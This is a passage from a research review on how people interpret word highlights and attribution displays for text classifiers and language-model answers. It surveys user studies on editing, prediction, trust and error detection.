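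The colours in the first of these two studies show how uncertain the model was about its own words, and those in the second show which phrases failed a check. Neither study tested input attribution, where the reader has a different task: working out what the model did with somebody else's text. The complaints about visual noise probably apply to attribution displays too, because they concern the amount of colour on the page, but the effects on agreement may not.

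### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to vary how concentrated the visible colour is while holding the text, task and attribution scores constant. The full and partial highlights in the toxicity study come closest, but they did not vary in shade, and many comments looked identical in both versions. The keyword highlights came from a different model, so they changed the attribution as well as the amount of colour. Huang and Chan also note the lack of large user studies comparing dense and sparse maps.

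Existing data might answer part of the question. In the importance-rating experiments with random scores, some sentences happened to have one strongly coloured word and others had several. The researchers tested whether a word's rating depended on its rank and the sentence's length, but not whether it depended on the spread of colour across the sentence. They could calculate the effective number of coloured words for every sentence and add it to their statistical model without recruiting new participants.

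## Whether readers take highlighted words as causes of the output

Schuff and colleagues measured how important a coloured word seems to readers, but not what readers think would happen without it. A reader may give "dull" a 6 out of 7 because they expect the classifier to change its answer if someone deletes the word, or because it is the harshest word in the review, and the rating doesn't show which.

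A reader takes a word as a cause of the output if they expect that removing or replacing it would change the output. This expectation can be wrong. For example, Model A from the first section needs only one of the words "dull" and "slow", so deleting "dull" alone doesn't change the output, however red the word is. An experiment that only measures how well people change or predict an output can't show whether they took the highlighted words as causes, because people who do badly may have ignored the highlights or followed misleading ones.

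In interviews, people can say in their own words whether they believe the highlighted words caused the output. Editing tasks show whether people act on that belief, if researchers log which words they change. Prediction tasks, in which people say what the model will do with an altered text, show whether the belief is correct. Researchers have used all three methods, though seldom on coloured text.

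### Editing fake hotel reviews

The most informative experiment is an editing task in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), which used classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this, so participants had few firm ideas about which words the models ought to use. The participants were 173 Mechanical Turk workers in seven groups of about 25.

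For each of 30 reviews, participants first guessed whether the model had labelled it fake or genuine. They then saw the model's answer and confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower the confidence or flip the label. The confidence figure updated a few seconds after each edit. In the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw highlights on the words, and these highlights updated too. The other ten reviews were a test without highlights, with one after every two training reviews so that people wouldn't forget what they had learned.

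Participants' edits could not change the experience the guest described. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but not add a complaint about rude staff. They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped label. On average they made 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's response to about 225 texts.

One of the two models was linear. It gave each word a fixed coefficient and added up the contributions of the words in the review. The highlights showed those coefficients, so a strongly highlighted word was almost by definition a cause of the model's output. The other model used BERT, a neural network whose response to a word depends on the rest of the text. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients.

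Two more groups saw highlights from an imitator, a linear model trained to copy BERT's answers on 13,700 other hotel reviews. The imitator agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these groups also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest coefficients for each class.

| Model and training display | Labels flipped, training | Labels flipped, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
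|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no highlights | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own coefficients | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, no highlights | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, imitator's coefficients | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitator's coefficients and cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

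The confidence drops are averages in percentage points. The training and test columns come from different reviews, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

While highlights based on the linear model's coefficients were on screen, people flipped more than four times as many labels as people without highlights. Most of that advantage disappeared at test, when the highlights were removed. The two groups then flipped almost the same share of labels, and the model's confidence fell by only 8.9 points for the group that had seen highlights, compared with 5.9 for the other group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level in their text but mark it only at the 10% level in their results table. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so there may have been no gain.

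For BERT, the LIME group did no better than the group without highlights, in training or at test. Integrated gradients helped in training, but the benefit didn't last into the test. The imitator's coefficients helped more in training, and the group that saw them also did better at test than the group without highlights, though that difference could be due to chance. Only the group with the list of cue words had a clear advantage at test, where its rate of flipped labels was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of the group without highlights (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6).

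The list probably helped because it contained words that the current review didn't. Highlights can only mark words already in the text, but someone who wants to replace a word also needs to know what to write instead. About 18% of the insertions at test contained a cue word, even though participants had seen the list only in training. A word's global coefficient is also the same in every review, so people can learn it, whereas a LIME score or an integrated gradient applies to only one review.

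None of the displays helped people guess the model's answer for a new review. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5% across the seven groups, against 50% for coin flips. Even with the linear model, which people often regard as easy to interpret, those who had seen the coefficients were right only 54.5% of the time. Learning that a few words push towards "fake" is evidently much easier than weighing all the words in a review.

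### Which words people changed

The words people chose to edit are more direct evidence of what they believed than their success at flipping labels. Arora and colleagues counted how often people deleted or replaced one of the 20% of words in a review with the strongest highlights. If people picked words at random, about 20% of their edits would fall on these words. The actual share was 42% to 49% for replacements and 32% to 40% for deletions, depending on the display.

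Someone's first edit of a review is better evidence of how they interpret the highlights, because they haven't yet seen how the model responds to their changes in that text. The next table compares the share of first replacements that fell on strongly highlighted words with the benefit of the highlights in training. The benefit is the estimated extra drop in the model's confidence compared with people who saw no highlights.

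| Highlights | First replacements on the strongest 20% | Extra confidence drop in training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 67.2% | −0.3 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 50.8% | 6.7 |
| BERT, imitator's coefficients | 47.1% | 11.7 |
| Linear, its own coefficients | 43.0% | 13.8 |

People followed the LIME highlights most often but gained nothing from them. They gained the most from the linear model's coefficients, which they followed least often. The LIME group behaved as though the red words controlled the output, even though those words were poor targets for this model. Four groups and two models are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that readers can be wrong when they treat highlighted words as causes.

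People in the LIME group may have noticed that replacing highlighted words did little to change the confidence figure, and turned to other words. Strongly highlighted words made up 67.2% of their first replacements but 49.2% of all their replacements. In the linear group, the share barely changed, from 43.0% to 41.8%. The LIME group might also have run out of highlighted words that were easy to replace.

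The comparison with 20% may overstate the effect somewhat. Even without highlights, people don't edit words at random. They seldom replace "the" or "of", and attribution methods often give such words low scores. A better baseline would be how often people without highlights edited the words that would have been red. The study included groups without highlights, but the published comparison uses the 20% figure.

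The larger limitation is that participants were told to lower the model's confidence and could earn a bonus for flipping a label, so they had reason to try any hint about where to start. Their edits are good evidence that people use highlights as causes when their task is to change the output. A shopper who sees a review flagged as fake, with some words in red, isn't trying to change the output and may never wonder what would happen if the words were different.

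### Predicting the model's answer to a changed text

Asking people to predict a model's output can test whether their causal beliefs are accurate, without requiring them to edit anything. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two kinds of these simulation tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In a forward test, people study examples with explanations and then predict the output for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. The counterfactual test is close to asking people whether a highlighted word made a difference.

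The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. They gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and a table of personal data used to predict income. Everyone made predictions about the same items before and after seeing explanations, so any improvement should be due to the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label or by always answering that the altered text would get the same prediction.

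LIME explanations of the film reviews raised accuracy by about one percentage point from a baseline of 63%, with a margin of error of almost ten points either way. In the counterfactual test, LIME raised accuracy by about five points across text and tables combined, with a wider margin of error. LIME clearly helped only on the tabular data, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Each combination of method and data had only a few participants, so the text result is compatible with either a useful benefit or harm.

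Participants saw each LIME explanation as a list of five words with numerical weights, along with a baseline and the predicted output, rather than as coloured text. Numerical weights are more precise than shades of red, so the weak result on text is discouraging for highlights. But highlighting keeps words in their sentence, unlike a list.

One of the counterfactual items shows how a sensible causal reading can fail. The model had rated this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." It switched to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given weights to five words, including all three that were replaced. Each weight was below 0.04 in size, against a baseline of 0.91. A reader who took the weights at face value would expect losing the three words to lower the output by less than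 0.12, which would leave the prediction safely positive. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people gave the right answer 7 times out of 13.

"Devoid" may have been responsible, but LIME could not have given it a weight because it wasn't in the original sentence. The hotel editors had the same difficulty when they looked for replacements. People usually want to know what happens when one word replaces another, which an attribution score doesn't show.

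Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME received the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.78. But people who rated an explanation higher were not clearly more likely to predict the model's answer correctly. Across 640 answers on text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. So people's feeling that they have seen the model's reasons is weak evidence that they can predict its answers.

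### Adding up the evidence

A newer study is more encouraging, though it used tables instead of text. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers, then ran an online study with 335 people. Each case had five attributes, such as alcohol and sulphates for wine quality. Some participants saw signed attributions, shown as coloured bars pointing towards one label or the other.

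All the students who saw the signed bars ended up roughly adding up the bars on each side and choosing the label with more support. They often looked only at the largest bars unless the case was close. In the online study, people who had trained with attributions predicted the model's answers better than those who never saw any, even when the bars were missing. The researchers had first excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the result applies to people who could already read the display.

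This differs from the results on hotel and film reviews, which may be because the same five attributes appear for every wine. Someone can learn that high alcohol tends to go with one label and apply that to the next wine, but a word that mattered in one hotel review may not occur in the next ten. The list of cue words may have worked in the hotel experiment because people could reuse it.

Adding up attributions recovers the output for the case on screen, at least with methods that satisfy completeness, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting a word. If "dull" is deleted, a reader who adds Shapley values would expect an output of 0.5 from model A and also from model B, which needs both words. Model A actually outputs 1, and model B outputs 0. The participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study never had to make this kind of prediction, so their success doesn't show that they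 would have got it right.

People may find such predictions difficult however the explanation is worded. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 volunteers predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. Some read causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". Others read counterfactual ones, which gave a lower amount that would have put him under the limit. Counterfactual explanations led to better predictions than plain descriptions of the outcome, but no better than causal explanations. People still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which people answered questions about changes to an input less accurately than they predicted the output for the unchanged input.

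No published study seems to have asked readers whether deleting a particular red word would change the prediction. Checking their answers would take only one extra run of the model per item.

### What people say about attributions

In interviews, some people treat attributions as causes of the output, and some also treat them as causes in the world. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people for *EUCA* in the Vancouver area in 2019. The participants were aged 19 to 73 and had no technical training in AI. They were shown paper cards with different forms of explanation for four imagined AI tools, which estimated house prices, predicted diabetes risk, drove a car and identified birds.

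Some participants assumed that attribution was causal, usually when they were looking for a way to improve the outcome. One saw that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and said, "I think I will focus on changing what I ate", instead of going to the gym. Another said that the bars showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". Nobody could know from the bars whether these plans would improve the person's health. A model can rely heavily on body weight because it is a good sign of diabetes risk, whether or not dieting would help this person.

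Jin and colleagues don't say how many people reasoned like this. One of the storyboards also encouraged it by asking participants to imagine that they wanted to lower their risk of diabetes. The cards used invented values instead of a real model's output, and none of the four tasks involved text. The interviews show that some laypeople make this mistake, but not how common it is or how often anyone makes it about coloured words.

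An attribution score alone doesn't justify extending a conclusion about the model to the world. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Janzing and colleagues on when attributions can be interpreted causally. The model has to approximate the expected outcome fairly well given its inputs, and the user has to specify correctly which variables influence which. A person looking at a bar chart on a card can't check either condition.

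### Guessing what a bar implies

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people make such inferences correctly. They call an explanation "leaky" if people can interpret it correctly only when they know details it hides. In interviews, nine laypeople looked at SHAP attributions for an imaginary applicant for a higher credit card limit. All nine correctly identified which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score.

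Four of them also inferred from the sign and size of a bar what would happen if the feature's value increased, and three inferred what the applicant should change. Five of the nine made at least one of these inferences. One argued that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and "we need to increase them". That doesn't follow, because the number of loans, for example, could contribute negatively because it is too high.

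The researchers then tested 316 people online, of whom 158 saw attributions and the rest saw another kind of explanation. Participants answered ten questions about two new applicants, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation". For those who saw attributions, this was the right answer to the six questions that asked what would happen if a feature increased, what single change would raise the score to 50, and whether a feature's role was the same for all applicants.

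The 54 people who saw only the attributions and a short note on what they meant were right in 67.6% of their answers to the answerable questions, but in only 28.7% of their answers to the six unanswerable ones. They could usually read the bars, but they also usually inferred more from them than the bars showed.

Another group did better after putting questions to a chatbot that explained when the attributions couldn't answer them. This group recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the figure rose to 65.7% when the chatbot also gave a different explanation that did contain the answer. The chatbot wasn't available during the test, so people had learned something about attributions that they could apply to new cases.

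The 28.7% doesn't measure how many people take attributions causally, because it includes the questions about all applicants, which test whether people generalise too far. People also expect test questions to have answers, so some may have guessed instead of admitting that they didn't know. However, participants also wanted causal information when they were free to choose what to ask. Of the questions about attributions that they asked the chatbot and the attributions couldn't answer, the most common kind was about what to change.

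This mistake may be less common with text. A number in a table can go up or down, and a bar doesn't show which way to move it, whereas a word is either present or absent, so the obvious change is to delete it. Whether deleting it changes the output as the score suggests depends on the attribution method, as the first section explained. Readers would make the equivalent of the applicants' mistake if they assumed that replacing "dull" with a milder word, such as "quiet", would bring part of the benefit of deleting it.

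### Inventing reasons for "Chicago"

Interviews show that people who see highlighted text look for a reason behind the highlights. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025), eight participants judged reviews of Chicago hotels with the help of a linear classifier. They saw its prediction and highlights on the predictive words. In another phase, each highlighted word came with a sentence from a language model about the writing habit that the word might reflect.

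"Chicago" is one of the words that the classifier associates with fake reviews. According to the paper, writers of fake reviews tend to repeat a hotel's full name, including the city, as an advertisement would. The word is a cause of the classifier's output but only a symptom of deception, so deleting it from a fake review makes the classifier less likely to label the review fake without making the review genuine.

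All eight participants said that the highlights alone confused them. One couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted. Participants tried to work out the reason, and when that failed they either ignored the highlights or settled on their own explanations, which differed from person to person. Qu and colleagues report this pattern for unexplained words in general, so we don't know what any participant made of "Chicago". In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 participants compared highlights with written explanations of fake reviews, and many also found the highlights confusing or arbitrary.

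Qu and colleagues describe the participants' explanations as often incorrect, but this is hard to establish because, as they acknowledge, no one knows the true reason a given word is predictive of deception. The interviews do show that participants wanted to know what a word had to do with lying, not just that the classifier responded to it, and that they came up with a connection themselves when the display didn't show one.

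That could mean the participants believed the word had changed the output and wondered why it would. They could equally have been trying to use the word as evidence about the review. The study's wording may have favoured the second reading, since the researchers described the highlighted words in the exit interview as "strong evidence for both labels". Eight participants are enough to show that a way of thinking exists, but the published quotations are too short to show which of the two these participants had in mind.

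### Evidence about the text, or advice on where to look

Most of the behaviour in these studies fits at least three interpretations of a highlight. Readers may take the highlighted word as a cause of the output, as evidence about the text, or as a suggestion to look there. Someone trying to make a negative review sound happier would change a highlighted "dull" whether they thought it caused the output, saw it as evidence of dislike, or just started with the coloured word.

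The readings have different implications when the highlighted word is poor evidence. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary classifier, described in the first section, labels a friendly review of a film about Iran as negative because of the word "Iran". What a reader expects would happen if the reviewer had written "Hawaii" depends on which reading they take.

| "Iran" in red is taken as | With "Hawaii" instead, the reader expects | About the reviewer, the reader concludes |
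|---|---|---|
| a cause of the output | that the label may change | nothing |
| evidence about the text | the same label, since the opinion is the same | that something about Iran displeased them |
| advice on where to look | nothing in particular | nothing until they have read the sentence |

There is evidence for each of the last two readings. In the importance ratings, people judged words partly by how much the words mattered to them, which suggests they were thinking about the text even when asked about the model. Some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed used attributions to check whether the AI gave weight to the same things they did. Two results from the previous section fit the reading of highlights as advice on where to look. People with highlights missed more toxic comments, and some readers of medical answers called the uncertainty colours an attention guide.

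The hotel experiment is the best evidence for the causal reading, partly because people have little idea what marks a fake review, so most highlighted words would not have struck them as evidence of anything. In the researchers' example, "My" and "family" are highlighted. Someone who replaces "My" is probably not doing so because the word sounds dishonest. But they may still have taken the colour as a hint about where to start, and they would soon have learned from the confidence figure whether the hint was good.

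The logs from that experiment could further distinguish two of the readings. If people replaced odd words such as "My" as readily as equally strongly coloured plausible ones such as "luxury", they were probably thinking about the model. If they replaced the plausible words more readily, their own view of the text was influencing them. The published results don't divide the edits this way.

The same person probably moves between these readings depending on what they are trying to do. The causal statements in the interviews came mostly from people who wanted a better outcome, and the edits came from people with the same aim. People deciding whether to believe a prediction have more use for evidence. If so, there may be no single answer to what readers take a highlight to mean, and we would learn little about applicants disputing a decision from a study of developers looking for faults.

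### Whether the display changes the reading

Researchers don't appear to have asked readers directly, in any published study, whether a highlighted word changed the output, supports the label or merely deserves attention. Xuan and colleagues came closest by including unanswerable questions, which reveal when people draw a conclusion that the display can't support. But those questions concerned bars for numerical features, and participants weren't offered a choice between interpretations. Until readers are asked directly, nobody can say whether a stronger colour, a second hue or a sparser display leads more of them to take highlighted words as causes of the output.

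One result suggests that showing the sign of an attribution affects how people use it. In a study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, some participants saw the attributions with the negative ones set to zero, so the bars showed how important an attribute was but not which label it favoured. According to the researchers' statistical models, 37% to 39% of these participants worked out for themselves which label each attribute favoured and then added up the evidence. Between 22% and 35% seem to have ignored the bars, and most of the rest looked for earlier cases that resembled the current one on the most important attributes. When the bars were signed, everyone whose answers weren't close to random fitted the adding strategy.

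By analogy, a two-hue text display might encourage readers to weigh words against each other as opposing influences on the output, while a one-hue display might leave them to decide what the colour is for. This is a guess, because it extrapolates from tables to text and from bars to coloured backgrounds. Adding up influences is also only one part of a causal reading, and it misleads when one word's effect depends on another.

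The hotel experiment only weakly suggests that concentration matters. For the same model and the same kind of review, 67.2% of first replacements fell on the strongest LIME highlights, compared with 50.8% on the strongest integrated gradients highlights. The confidence intervals don't overlap (62.8% to 71.5%, and 46.2% to 55.4%). LIME may have put most of the colour on a few words, making them look like the ones to change. It may also have picked words that were easier to replace, such as adjectives with obvious synonyms. Arora and colleagues didn't set out to vary concentration and don't report how concentrated the highlights were.

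## How highlights affect belief that the output is right

People who have to accept or reject an output may care whether it is right but not how the model produced it. For example, a moderator wants to know whether a comment is toxic, and a student wants to know whether a sum is right. Highlights influence these judgements too, even when the highlights carry no information about the model.

One reason is that highlights direct readers' attention. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, people who saw highlights without a prediction missed more toxic comments, probably because they paid less attention to the unmarked words. Highlights also speed up checking, which leaves readers less time to notice a mistake.

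Highlighted words also look like reasons, so they suggest that evidence for the output exists. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) cites a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason. A nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a real one, and the quality of the reason mattered only when complying had larger consequences.

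### Stated trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers use "trust" for different measurements. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often their decisions match the model's output, and accuracy is how often their decisions are right.

In a task with two possible answers, agreement and accuracy depend on the model's accuracy $a$, the share $r$ of its correct outputs that people accept, and the share $w$ of its wrong outputs that they accept:

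$$\text{agreement} = a r + (1 - a) w$$

$$\text{accuracy} = a r + (1 - a)(1 - w)$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and people accept 80% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. They then judge 76% of outputs accurately. If highlights make them accept ten percentage points more of both kinds, their accuracy rises to 84%, although they are no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With a model that is right half the time, the same change would leave their accuracy at 60%. A gain in accuracy can therefore come from accepting more of a good model's outputs, whether correct or wrong.

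### Real and random highlights on hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. A linear classifier labelled 87% of the reviews correctly.

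The highlights marked the ten words in each review with the largest coefficients. In the "heatmap" version, darker blue meant a larger coefficient, and the colours didn't show which class a word supported. Some groups also saw the classifier's predicted label.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
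| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

When people saw no predicted label, highlights improved their accuracy only slightly, and some of this improvement probably came from the three training reviews. One participant noticed that "My" and "I" were common in the fake example and looked for the same pattern afterwards. When people did see a label, adding the heatmap raised their accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as telling them how accurate the classifier was.

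Lai and Tan showed another group the label with the same number of words highlighted at random, to find out how much of the effect depended on which words were highlighted. People agreed with the classifier 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Both figures were significantly higher than with the label alone, so even random highlights made people follow the classifier more often.

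The real highlights may have given people useful information, as Lai and Tan infer from the 5.3-point gap, but greater agreement doesn't show that people became better at spotting mistakes. As a rough check, we can apply the formulas above to a classifier that is right 87% of the time. With 78.7% agreement and 72.5% accuracy, people accepted about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. That difference was not statistically significant, whereas the group with random highlights accepted a significantly larger share of correct predictions than of wrong ones. Each group made only about 200 judgements on wrong predictions, so this is weak evidence that random highlights were better, but it doesn't support the idea that real highlights exposed the classifier's errors.

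If people accepted the same shares of correct and wrong predictions from a classifier that was right half the time, their accuracy would be about 53%, close to their accuracy without help. Most of the heatmap's benefit seems to have come from people following a classifier that was much better at the task than they were.

People also followed the classifier more often when the display stated its accuracy, even when the stated figure was a false 50%. Agreement dropped by about 10% when the display added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". People apparently took the number as a recommendation until they understood what it meant.

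### Faithful and random highlights on tweets

Papenmeier and colleagues measured both stated trust and behaviour. They asked people to imagine moderating a company's social media account and to label 15 tweets as offensive or not. Participants then labelled the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's prediction shown. Any label they changed could therefore be due to the classifier.

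The 286 people with valid data were divided among nine conditions, which combined each of three classifiers with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, the last because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. The highlights marked four of the about 14 or 15 words in each tweet. To check the highlights, the researchers gave the classifiers only the marked words. The faithful words reproduced the original prediction in at least 97% of cases, compared with 72% to 77% for the random words.

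The table shows average stated trust from a 19-item questionnaire. The last column shows how often people switched from their own correct label for a tweet to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
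| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Highlights never raised the trust people reported. With the 97% classifier, they lowered it but apparently made people more willing to accept a mistake. People who saw no highlights reported the most trust and were the least likely to switch to a wrong label.

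The 36% figure rests on very few decisions. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had at most one chance to be misled. With around 30 people per condition, 36% is about 11 people and 6% is about two. The 76% classifier gives a better test because it made three or four mistakes per set, and there the highlights made almost no difference. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the behavioural results ambiguous.

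Random highlights may even have helped some people with the 76% classifier. When people first made the same mistake as the classifier, they corrected it 19% of the time with random highlights, 9% with faithful ones and 5% with none. Someone might well look again at a tweet labelled offensive if the highlighted words were irrelevant ones such as "the" and "today".

### Why random highlights had different effects

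Random highlights increased agreement with the classifier on hotel reviews but lowered stated trust in the tweet classifier that was 76% accurate. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Lai and Tan, who studied the hotel reviews, use "trust" to mean agreement and didn't measure it with a questionnaire. The behavioural results still differ, since random highlights on tweets clearly changed how often people accepted the classifier's mistakes only with the best classifier, if at all.

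The difficulty of the task is a likely reason. People can't tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so they have no good way to judge whether a highlighted word is relevant. Most people have an opinion about whether a tweet is offensive, and they can see that a random word has nothing to do with it. The participants had also labelled the same tweets themselves beforehand, which gave them an answer to defend. The toxicity experiment fits this explanation, because its highlights barely changed how often people agreed with the model. But the three experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied difficulty alone.

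### Highlights without a model's answer

Highlights shown without a prediction can't make people accept one, so they can only affect decisions by changing how people read. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested such highlights on three questions: whether a research abstract described a study of people over 60, whether it described technology for social contact, and whether an Amazon review was about a book.

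Crowdworkers marked passages that supported their own answers, and two researchers judged how useful each passage was. Four groups of new workers then saw documents, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% had useful highlights. A fifth group saw all the markings for a document combined, and a sixth saw no highlights. The first experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers.

Good highlights saved time but didn't significantly improve accuracy. On the book question, the median time per decision fell from 15.62 seconds without highlights to 9.45 seconds when all of them were useful, while median accuracy stayed at 94%. In a second experiment with longer pages of abstracts, highlights cut the median time by 44%, from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds, and accuracy again didn't change. Highlights also made the work look easier, and 41% of the workers assigned to the highlighted version took the task,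 compared with 23% of those assigned to the plain one.

Poor highlights lowered accuracy, especially when mixed with some good ones. On the book question, workers who saw useful highlights on a third of the documents were significantly less accurate than every other group, including those who saw no useful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people who never saw a useful highlight learned to ignore the highlights. This fits the technology question, where that group decided fastest.

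Workers did much worse on the technology question when the highlights were misleading. On abstracts whose highlights the researchers had rated as bad, the F1 score was 0.178 when a third of the documents had useful highlights and 0.551 when two thirds did, compared with 0.717 over all abstracts when no highlights were shown. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a passage that misled the first group of workers may come from an abstract that is hard to classify anyway.

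The researchers also tested highlights from three language models of the time. Between 18% and 62% of these were useful, depending on the model and question, and classification was mostly no better or worse than without highlights. One model, trained to find answers in a text, marked a passage even when the abstract contained nothing relevant. An attribution display with per-text scaling has the same fault, because it gives the highest-scoring word the strongest colour even when its score is low, as with "Friday" in "The film opens on Friday".

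### Highlights that a language model writes

The clearest evidence about error detection comes from highlights that do not show attribution scores. In *HoT* (short for "Highlighted Chain of Thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts. The model then writes a step-by-step answer with matching tags wherever it uses those facts, and software turns the tags into colours. For example, a price has the same colour in the question and in the calculation.

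The model writes the tags as part of its text, and nobody measures how much a tagged phrase influenced the answer. A phrase without a tag may have influenced it just as much. The colours show what the model presented as its evidence, but readers could easily mistake them for a record of how it reached the answer.

For the user study, Nguyen and colleagues chose 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a second copy of each without the highlighting tags. They assigned 63 students to see either highlighted or plain answers. Each student judged ten answers and had up to two minutes for each.

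| Answers | Average time | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.38 s | 78.82% | 72.21% |
| Highlighted | 47.26 s | 84.48% | 54.83% |

Students who saw highlights were about 24% faster and accepted 6 percentage points more of the correct answers. They also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% in the group without highlights. The standard deviations in the paper suggest that the increase in accepted wrong answers is the more reliable result. If the deviations describe differences between students and the groups were about the same size, this 17-point increase is more than twice its standard error, while the 6-point increase for correct answers is smaller than its standard error.

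A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the judgement as "incorrect", reasoning that the student had failed to verify the answer. A timeout was therefore scored as a right judgement if the answer was wrong, and as a mistake if the answer was correct. Students with plain answers were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. We can't tell how much this affected the results without knowing the number of timeouts.

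The errors students missed help explain the result. In one example, a festival costs 420, a youth club pays a fifth of it, and the organiser already has 90. The model highlighted the right facts and worked out the club's share as 84, but did not subtract it and answered 330 instead of 246. In another, a passage described three field goals by the same player, and the model highlighted two and answered "two". Someone who checks the coloured facts against the question finds that they match. The mistake is in a missing step or an uncoloured fact, and the highlights don't draw attention to either.

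Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are usually right. They estimate an average gain of about three percentage points across 17 datasets by combining the students' accuracy with each model's accuracy. The next table applies the same calculation to four levels of model accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Readers' accuracy, plain | Readers' accuracy, highlighted | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, plain | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, highlighted |
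|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 139 | 226 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 69 | 113 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 14 | 23 |

Above a break-even model accuracy of about 75%, readers with highlights make more correct judgements than readers without them, but they still accept about 60% more wrong answers. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a correct homework answer wastes a few minutes, while accepting a wrong drug dose could injure someone.

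The calculation also assumes that people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers however accurate the model is, but they might check less carefully after seeing fifty correct answers in a row. The study used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. A tool that uses a newer model would therefore be closer to the bottom of the table, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

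### Fading doubtful highlights

Nguyen and colleagues propose reducing this overtrust by making highlights fainter where confidence is lower. A second language model rates confidence in each tag as low, medium or high, based on whether the tagged fact matters for the question and whether the matching tags in the question and answer mean the same thing.

In a trial on 240 answers, half of them wrong, 13.8% of the tags in wrong answers had low confidence, compared with 6.0% in correct answers. But 73.0% of the tags in wrong answers had high confidence, so most wrong answers would look much as they do now. Faint tags would also cause false alarms. If a model is right 90% of the time and its right and wrong answers have similar numbers of tags, only about one in five low-confidence tags would come from a wrong answer.

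The researchers didn't test the fading on readers. In the importance-rating experiments, people took pale words to be unimportant or even ignored by the model, so a reader might skip a faint highlight that the designer wanted them to check. A dotted outline or a question mark might express doubt better than a paler colour.

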